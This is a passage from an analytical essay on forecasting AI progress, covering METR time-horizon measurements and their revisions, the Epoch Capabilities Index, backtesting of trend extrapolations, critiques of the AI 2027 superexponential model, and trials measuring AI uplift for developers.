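Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative, that a single number describes an AI's ability, and that the human times are accurate. Witkin disputes that the tasks are representative and that the times are accurate. As METR acknowledges, software scores all the tasks, none of them involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also calls the group of people METR timed "exceedingly small" and biased. Even if every timing were perfect, success on such tasks might not lead to useful work.

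The task times are least reliable for long tasks, which forecasts now depend on most. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. If its times are too long by the same factor for tasks of every length, all horizons will be too long by that factor, but their growth rate will be right. If that factor is larger for longer tasks, the trend will look too steep. A forecaster can check for this by comparing estimated and measured times on tasks that have both.

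Outside software, the time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AIs. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian note that human time correlated only weakly with AI success when METR tried video understanding. They also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), which found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for "all work" would therefore need its own evidence that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AIs.

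### Revisions of the record

When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks and moved to different software for running the tests. Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, but some were very different:

| Model | 50% horizon on the old tasks | 50% horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
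| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models were the same, but estimates for the older ones fell and estimates for the newer ones rose, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, nevertheless treated faster progress as the most relevant news in the update.

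Mixing results from different versions of the task set can produce growth that appears in neither version. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose 2.1-fold on the old tasks and 1.5-fold on the new ones. Someone who recorded GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks in 2025 (138 minutes) and later compared it with Opus 4.5's on the new tasks (320 minutes) would calculate a 2.3-fold rise.

The same tasks can produce different horizon estimates when run on different software. When METR ran its old tasks on both software systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributed most of the January revisions to the new tasks and random noise, and only a small share to the software.

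On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals nearly six weeks of progress, so a model that had narrowly met a milestone could fall short of it after the correction.

Forecasters should save the data they used and grade the forecast on that version. If METR stops updating that version, they can repeat the original fit on the new one, using only models that were out when they made the forecast, and compare the new trend line with the values for later models. This works only if the older models have values on the new version. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available, so its values for GPT-2 and GPT-3 still come from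 the old tasks.

### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

METR can locate an AI's 50% point only if its suite includes tasks that the AI usually fails. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, could do some of the hardest tasks in the newer suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee pointed out that this left unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

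If an AI succeeds on 90% of 16-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer, the formula has to extrapolate to find the task length at which the AI's success rate would fall to 50%. That length is about 110 hours if the slope β is 0.8 and about 720 hours if it is 0.4, and the available data may not be enough to distinguish between these slopes.

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, a lower or higher value for a later model would be poor evidence that progress had slowed or accelerated. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related complaint that getting a few long tasks right through luck or overfitting could raise a model's horizon.

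Adding long tasks makes horizon estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Requiring a higher success rate also helps, because it shortens the horizons that the tasks have to measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos an 80% horizon of four hours, well inside the range of the suite. This is a good reason to follow the 80% trend once the 50% trend reaches its ceiling. But a forecaster can't keep raising the required success rate. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

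METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could now do tasks that take people about a working week, and that the exponential trend had continued. But the update also added much longer tasks to the suite, so any difference from Mythos's value in May would reflect both progress and the change in tasks.

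According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also included open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite with only automatically scored tasks would have missed these weaknesses, however long its tasks were.

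METR has also proposed a measure with no pass mark, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI and human researchers produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, in which six AIs had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. An AI can't get full marks on such a task, because a faster method may always exist. The human side of the comparison is weak, though, because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates of how much work each improvement took. METR calls the resulting cost very uncertain.

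### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the shortage of hard tasks by combining many existing benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the original method. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, and assume that

**expected score = σ(s × (C − D))**

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link their tests.

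Epoch AI's index can follow progress for longer than any single benchmark, because harder benchmarks can take over when models approach 100% on older ones. The index is less reliable at the top of its range, where Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet. They also admit that one number can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images.

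An index value has no natural unit, so people often convert it into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion to about 60% of the models in METR's data and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. Naam gives a rule of thumb of about five index points for each doubling of the 80% horizon. Such conversions are tempting when METR lacks tasks long enough to measure the best models. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the relationship between index and horizon in older models still holds, so it isn't an independent check on METR's trend.

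Agreement between indicators can also come from a shared bias. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of the measures it examined. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused their training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each capability instead of a single best value. One can then calculate, for example, the probability that one model is more capable than another. On its *Publications* page, Epoch AI says the change gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between models. The error bars in Ho and colleagues' paper instead showed how far a value could move before the fit became 5%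 worse.

A change like this can affect whether a forecast counts as correct. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores even if Epoch AI revises its method, though the person who settles the question may adjust the scores if their meaning changes. Ho and colleagues suggest describing progress in multiples of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Changing only the index's units would not affect a forecast stated that way.

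### Telling a slowdown from a worn-out measure

An indicator may stop rising because AI progress has slowed, because the suite has run out of hard tasks, or because nobody has measured the latest models. These explanations predict different things:

| What to check | Progress has slowed | The hard tasks have run out | The record is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks in the suite | New models keep failing tasks that people can do | New models pass nearly all of them | The newest models have no results |
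| 80% horizon | Levels off too | Keeps rising for a while | Stops at the same model as the 50% horizon |
| Margin of error | Stays about the same | The upper limit becomes very high | Does not change |
| Measures with room left | Level off | Keep rising | Keep rising if someone has updated them |

Tasks that AIs fail need careful checking, because a faulty task can stay unsolved however good AIs become. Most of the tasks that METR changed or removed in January 2026 had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. The best evidence that a task is sound is that a person has completed it, which is another reason to time people on the longest tasks.

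OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a measure that is still far from its maximum. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. If METR's trend had flattened in those months, these figures would have been a reason to suspect a problem with METR's tasks before concluding that progress had slowed. But they are OpenAI's own estimates for its own work, so they wouldn't be enough by themselves to show which explanation was right.

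Readers can easily mistake an outdated record for a plateau. METR's chart stopped at Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the next version came out in November. In the meantime, METR's page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without time horizons. METR tells readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

Even a complete record of public models leaves out those that companies use only internally. A company may reach a milestone internally before any public model does, so a forecast should state which models count. METR's investigation of Anthropic included some internal models. It found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest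 internal models, was 1.7. That difference is small compared with the interval, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, argues that the internal models rule out one reading of the public data, in which there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement.

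## Testing the curve and its uncertainty

Even a sound indicator can support very different dates, because the forecaster still has to choose a curve to extend it. For example, METR's doubling time more than halves if the fit starts in 2024 rather than 2019. Someone who chooses by looking at the chart can easily pick the curve that agrees with what they already believed. It is better to test how well each method would have forecast data its user had not yet seen.

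### How to run a backtest

To *backtest* a method, a forecaster picks a past date, fits the curve to the data up to then, and compares its forecasts with what happened later. They then move the date forward one step and repeat, which gives errors for many starting dates and for forecasts of different lengths. If the indicator grows exponentially, they should measure the errors in doublings, so that forecasting 10 when the answer is 20 counts the same as forecasting 100 when the answer is 200. They should also compare the method with a simple model, such as a constant doubling time fitted to all the data. If a model with nine parameters has errors no smaller than the simple model's, its extra parameters haven't improved the forecast.

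The old results listed in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) allow a very small backtest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on the original tasks. METR's report the next month gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025 alone. Nine months after Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. Extrapolating from Sonnet's value at the seven-month rate gives 137 minutes, about 1.1 doublings too low, while the 3.5-month rate gives 333 minutes, about 0.2 doublings too high.

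The shorter window did better, but this is a single comparison, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 (110 to 1,268 minutes) includes both predictions. Few forecasters would have chosen the faster rate at the time, because it came from only about six models and using it meant discarding five years of data. To avoid this hindsight bias, a forecaster can fix a rule before the test, such as "always use the last two years", and apply it at every starting date.

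### How errors grow with distance

METR's record is too short for a thorough backtest. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, addressed the same problem by pooling data from many technologies. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they used the five most recent yearly changes at that point to forecast costs in every later year on record. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

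Their basic model is a *random walk with drift*. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

**y this year = y last year + μ + shock**

where μ is the average yearly change and the shocks are random, with standard deviation σ. The effect of a shock is permanent. If solar panels become unexpectedly cheap this year, the next forecast starts from the new low price. Fitting a straight line by ordinary regression treats the same surprise as a temporary departure, so it predicts that the price will return to the line.

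To forecast τ steps ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average of the last *m* changes. Their forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds σ²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated average change is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/*m*, and the forecast repeats that mistake at every step, which adds σ²τ²/*m*. Together these give

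**error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)**

With six past changes, the standard deviation of the error is 1.08σ one step ahead, 2.12σ three steps ahead and 3.46σ six steps ahead. At six steps, the two sources of error are equal. When the forecast covers more steps than the data, most of the error comes from not knowing the true slope.

Suppose an indicator has doubled twice a year on average for six years, and σ is half a doubling. The forecast for three years ahead is six more doublings, with a standard error of about 1.1 doublings, or roughly half a year of growth. For six years ahead, the standard error is 1.7 doublings, or about ten months of growth. These figures assume that the forecaster knows σ. If they estimate it from the same six annual changes, the expected squared error, relative to that estimate, is two-thirds larger.

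In the backtest, errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced this to *autocorrelation*, the tendency of good years to follow good years. With autocorrelation set to match their data, the error six steps ahead rises from about 3.5σ to 4.5σ. AI progress may have the same tendency, since a successful technique can spread from one company to the next over several releases.

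They also found that longer fitting windows gave smaller errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they could test properly. This is a good reason not to discard old data just because recent growth has been faster. But the test covered only technologies that turned out to improve. For example, it left out nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the early days of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. Error bars from this sample are therefore likely to be too narrow for a technology whose future improvement is in doubt.

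METR's data also differ from cost records in that part of the variation between models is measurement noise, which doesn't carry over to the next model. If a model's measured horizon is too high because it succeeded by luck on a few long tasks, a forecast that starts from that horizon will also be too high. This is a reason to start from the fitted line instead. But Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk, which starts from the latest value, predicted costs better than the line, especially over short periods, so it makes sense to backtest both starting points.

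Agreement between two extrapolations of the same history is weak evidence that either is right, because both can be wrong in the same way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods' errors had the same sign and a similar size.

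### How the fitting window moves the date

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A work month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings above that. The table gives the wait at each of METR's doubling times:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 25 months | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
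| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

The starting level adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of window. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a true starting value of 66 hours would shorten the wait to six months, and one of 5 hours would lengthen it to 22 months.

The level and the rates in this calculation also come from different versions of the data. METR published the rates in January 2026, but the 12-hour figure includes its March correction. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that correction lowered recent models' horizons more than earlier models', so growth in the corrected data is slightly slower. Even the largest cut, 20%, would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about four days, because it removes about a third of a doubling from the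 roughly eight that this rate implies over two years.

A forecaster who can't decide between the windows can give each one a probability and combine the three forecasts, each with its own error. This is better than averaging the doubling times to get a single curve, which hides the disagreement. Farmer and Lafond's results support giving the long window substantial weight, while the small backtest above favours the short one.

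### Will the faster rate last?

The faster growth since 2024 could be a lasting increase in the growth rate. It could also be a one-off boost, after which horizons grow at the old rate from a higher level. Or it could be mostly noise, in which case later models should fall back towards the old line.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster growth in horizons comes from a one-off boost that will fade in 2026 or 2027. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning used little of the companies' computing power at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total spending. Once it takes up a large share of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total for long. Horizons should then return to doubling about every seven months. After two years of 3.5-month doublings, they would still be about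 ten times longer than the old trend predicted, so models would stay about two years ahead of that trend.

This argument is testable because it depends on a specific cause. It would be wrong if reinforcement learning stopped gaining share and horizons kept doubling every three or four months. The post also notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up at about the same time, which makes a quirk of METR's tasks a less likely explanation. One commenter thought the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier slope after o3, as expected under this argument. The post's writer replied that the 50% horizon didn't show the same clear slowdown and wanted more data before drawing a conclusion about the trend.

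Even after a year, a single measurement as imprecise as METR's for Opus 4.6 couldn't reliably distinguish an 89-day doubling time from a 196.5-day one. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach about 206 hours a year later at the faster rate and about 43 hours at the slower one, a 4.7-fold difference. But the upper limit of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same complaint about the older data. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

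In its November 2026 update, METR reportedly estimated the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Extrapolating seven months from Opus 4.6 with the three doubling times gives about 62, 37 and 25 hours. The estimate is closest to the middle prediction, which comes from the fit since 2023. However, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 would contain all three predictions.

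The choice of 2024 as the breaking point needs its own test, because someone who searches a noisy chart for a bend will nearly always find one, and the growth after it will look unusually fast. The evidence for a break is stronger if the date was chosen using information outside the chart, such as when companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and if models released after the forecaster named the break still follow the new slope.

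### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the code behind Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. The forecast's write-up described the superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, but gave no equation for the horizon over time, so titotal derived one.

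If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, then *n* doublings take *T* × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*) / *a* months. Solving for *n* and doubling the starting horizon that many times gives

**horizon after t months = starting horizon × (1 − a × t / T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))**

Because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*/*a*. With the forecast's median values, this happens after 45 months. The curve starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and reaches about 38 hours after two years, five working years after three years, and nine million working years after 44 months.

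The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends heavily on *a*. Raising *a* from 10% to 20% halves the wait to 22.5 months. The original model fixed *a* at 10% in every superexponential simulation, and titotal rightly objected that this left out one of the most influential uncertainties in the forecast. Lifland's update, published that month, let *a* vary.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary but defended superexponential growth in general. The disputed curve made the early dates much more probable, but he said that even without superexponential growth, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would remain more than 10% likely under the rest of the model.

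One of the original arguments for the curve was in fact evidence against it. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that companies had once waited longer before releasing a finished model, citing reports of seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. They took the shrinking delay as support for superexponential growth. But if GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and Grok 3 only one month before, the time between their completion dates was six months longer than the time between their release dates. Correcting for this makes the estimate of recent growth slower. Lifland accepted the point and withdrew the argument.

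### Running the model backwards

A model of steadily accelerating progress also implies how fast progress was in the past, so one can test it by running it backwards. Lifland and Jurkovic's model included a second source of acceleration in every curve, AI speeding up AI research, so even the curve they called exponential was superexponential. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have made this clearer.

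The model set the present speedup of algorithmic research from AI at about 1.1 and raised it as AI approached the superhuman coder. A speedup of 1 means no help from AI, so the value should never fall below 1, but when titotal ran the formula back to 2022, it gave about 0.6. The formula therefore implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI assistance had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. To get 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the same formula, titotal had to lower the speedup at the superhuman coder to 1.17, which would be hardly any acceleration.

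This is a real inconsistency, and Lifland did not rebut it. He said that he and Kokotajlo had not looked into it deeply and that it mostly concerned the original version of the model. Future speedups could still be large, because a different formula could have almost no speedup before 2025 and a large one later, when AI can do more of the research. But historical data no longer supports the forecast, because the part of the curve that overlaps with that data was wrong.

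The forecast's preferred method had a similar problem with a curve that levels off. It started from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning research tasks on which a reference solution scores 1.0. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal left the ceiling free, the fit put it at about 0.5, which implied that AIs had almost reached their maximum. Lifland objected that this made no sense when better solutions existed. He was right, but his objection also confirms that the early data could not determine the ceiling. More seriously, the simulations used each forecaster's own guess of when AIs would master the benchmark instead of the fitted curve. Lifland defended such judgements and agreed to explain them better, but said it might be best to drop RE-Bench from the model.

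### Several curves through the same points

In a further test, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's original data. One had the AI 2027 form, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later one 8.4% shorter than the last, and the other accelerated more gently. Both had three free parameters and fitted the 11 points about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. Lifland replied that the gentler curve seemed less plausible to him if growth is superexponential at all, which is a judgement about how AI works that the fit cannot support.

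Six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, according to titotal, gave these dates for the 80% horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need:

| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
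| Gently accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Later data have narrowed the list of candidate curves. The two steepest predicted an 80% horizon of about 250 hours by mid-2026, but GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon that September was about a working week, probably at the easier 50% level. The slow exponential was too low. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, it reaches about 55 minutes in April 2026, whereas Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours. Doubling every 3.5 months comes much closer, at a little over three hours. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but not by enough to explain an error of more than two doublings.

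The surviving curves will be harder to separate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's newer data, which runs up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025: an exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four had almost the same accuracy scores. The curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon. An equal mix of the two accelerating curves gave an average date of about April 2031 for reaching a 125-year horizon at 80% success, and the exponential gave an average date about 1.7 years later.

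Thomas Kwa of METR commented that the older data should favour the exponential or a slightly accelerating curve. Adding those data to the post's analysis left the scores close but revealed a bend that none of the smooth curves followed well.

Those scores are a weak test of forecasting. They measure how well the fit predicts each task result when that result alone is left out. A model's results on other tasks already show how capable it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. To compare shapes, a forecaster should leave out every model released after a certain date and predict those models' results.

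Even this test needs years of data to distinguish some curves. With the forecast's 15-minute start and 4.5-month first doubling, a constant doubling time gives 111 minutes after 13 months and the 10% curve gives 141, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After three years, they give 64 hours and five working years, respectively.

The authors and titotal disagreed most about what to do in the meantime. Lifland thought a model should include important effects even when there is no data to estimate them, and he called the forecast the least bad one available. His argument is reasonable, since leaving out the effect of AI on AI research means assuming it is zero. But titotal was right that such a model isn't empirically validated, and that adding parameters to a short, noisy record can make a forecast worse. A forecaster can address both points by publishing the plain exponential next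 to the full model, so that readers can see how many months of the difference come from judgement.

### The Think Fast forecast

AI models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, estimated how long a task they could do without that step, which is called their no-CoT time horizon. It used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and estimated its 50% horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. If that estimate is right, Astra passed the 7 minutes forecast for 2028 more than a year early, and may already have reached the 30 minutes forecast for the end of the decade.

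The size of the miss is uncertain because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. The usual fit to the 31 benchmarks that require short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. To get a usable estimate, the post added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter asked what evidence supported the assumption. The reply was that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that the central estimate stayed between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours with other numbers and lengths of imaginary benchmarks.

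Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance did not vary gives some support without using imaginary tasks. The resulting estimate is about 9 minutes, which is still above 7 minutes and is probably too low, because it ignores the tests that Astra had mastered. Astra also matched or beat GPT-5.5, whose estimated horizon was 3 minutes, on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. The forecast was very probably too slow, but the number of doublings it missed by is unknown.

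A jump from 3 minutes to 19 would be 2.7 doublings in a single step, when the forecast was for roughly one doubling a year from 2028. Someone who extends the old regression line would expect later models to fall back towards it. Under Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the next forecast would start from 19 minutes, its yearly growth rate would rise by only a fraction of the jump, and its error bars would become much wider.

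## Testing the step from indicator to transformative AI

The *Think Fast* forecast failed because models improved faster than its curve. A forecaster can also get the date wrong even after predicting every future value of an indicator correctly. The threshold may be in the wrong place, so the indicator crosses it and the predicted event doesn't follow. Or the indicator may stop tracking the event, for instance if companies start training their models on the kind of task the indicator contains.

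If the threshold is 20 times too low and the indicator doubles every four months, the forecast date is about 17 months too early. A forecaster can't calculate the error this way if the indicator has stopped tracking the event, because its value is then no longer evidence of how close the event is. Forecasters can test for this by checking whether AI is becoming more useful in real work as the indicator rises.

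### Lifland and Erdil on what benchmarks show

Eli Lifland treats benchmarks as a good starting point for predicting automated research. In his "benchmarks and gaps" argument, he predicts when AI will make algorithms improve about five times faster than they would without any AI built after 2024. He thinks AI would reach this point if it could do nearly all research engineering and had at least the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. He therefore predicts when AIs will master METR's RE-Bench, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. For example, real projects often lack quick feedback and include many uncommon tasks that an AI must do reliably.

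Ege Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, interpreted the same progress very differently and gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work. He knew of no trend that pointed to AI automating everything in two or three years. He also expected *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, to cause serious trouble once companies tried to build AI agents. Benchmarks could miss this weakness because they mostly contain tasks that people find hard. Most importantly, he doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development through better software alone.

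They differ partly because they chose different events to forecast, and remote work includes far more than coding. But they also disagree about the gaps. A colleague of Lifland's asked why a gap should take years to close once AI research runs at five times its old speed. At that speed, ten years of ordinary progress would take two. This argument holds if more research of the present kind can produce the missing skills. If those skills need a new approach to training, faster engineering may not bring that approach much closer.

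Estimating the gaps is also risky because AI's current weaknesses can be a poor guide to its future ones. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 expected computerisation to depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency. Models that learned from unlabelled data then made such planning unnecessary. This counts equally against Lifland's list of gaps and Erdil's confidence that agents will stumble.

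### Tasks that are easy to check

AIs do much better on tasks where they can check their own work. Redwood Research looked at software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, such as replicating an existing program. It estimated that on 1 March 2026, public models with good supporting software had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That was about 20 times longer than their horizon on METR's suite. It thought their horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite.

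Time horizons on the two kinds of task therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60. At the 3.5-month doubling time that Redwood gives for 2025, this is 19 to 21 months of progress. A forecaster who measures the horizon on easily checked tasks but bases the threshold on ordinary company work could be wrong by that much from this mismatch alone.

This is because an AI can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat, and a bad decision rarely ruins the project. When Redwood's researcher tried this on two large software projects, the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, although the code quality was low. On an AI research task where others had already found the easy improvements, they made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were bad at finding promising ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

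Most AI research resembles the second case. Checking a result often takes an expensive training run, and choosing the experiment takes judgement. According to Redwood, this judgement is improving substantially more slowly than AIs' general ability to act on their own. These tests come from one researcher, but they give a reason to expect AIs to reach long time horizons well before they automate research. They also show that Erdil's worry about agents can't apply to all work, since AIs already do months' worth of some kinds of work.

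### METR's trials with developers

A direct way to test whether AI speeds up engineers is to randomly allow it for some of their tasks and forbid it for others. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects and recorded how long each one took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

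In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part before, covering more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. To turn a change in time into a speedup, one divides 1 by the new time as a share of the old:

**uplift = 1 / (1 + change in time)**

This gives an uplift of 1.22 for the returning developers (interval 0.92 to 1.61) and 1.04 for the others (0.92 to 1.18). These figures match the range of 1.04 to 1.2 that the AI Futures Project uses. Both intervals include 1, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The first trial's uplift was 0.84.

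METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

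Suppose the tasks that developers keep out of the trial would take 30% of their time without AI, and AI makes those tasks five times as fast. If AI makes the rest 1.2 times as fast, the trial will measure an uplift of 1.2, although the true uplift is about 1.55. METR thinks its result is probably a lower bound, but it expects the bias to be limited because most developers and tasks stayed in the trial.

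It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the results. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some didn't finish all the tasks for which METR forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR is considering either allowing or forbidding AI for all of a developer's tasks. That would remove much of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would give people who like AI even more reason not to take part.

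### Surveys and merged code

Surveys can include people who would refuse to take part in a trial. According to the AI Futures Project, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in company surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in the roughly seven months between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. The Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's usual capability trend.

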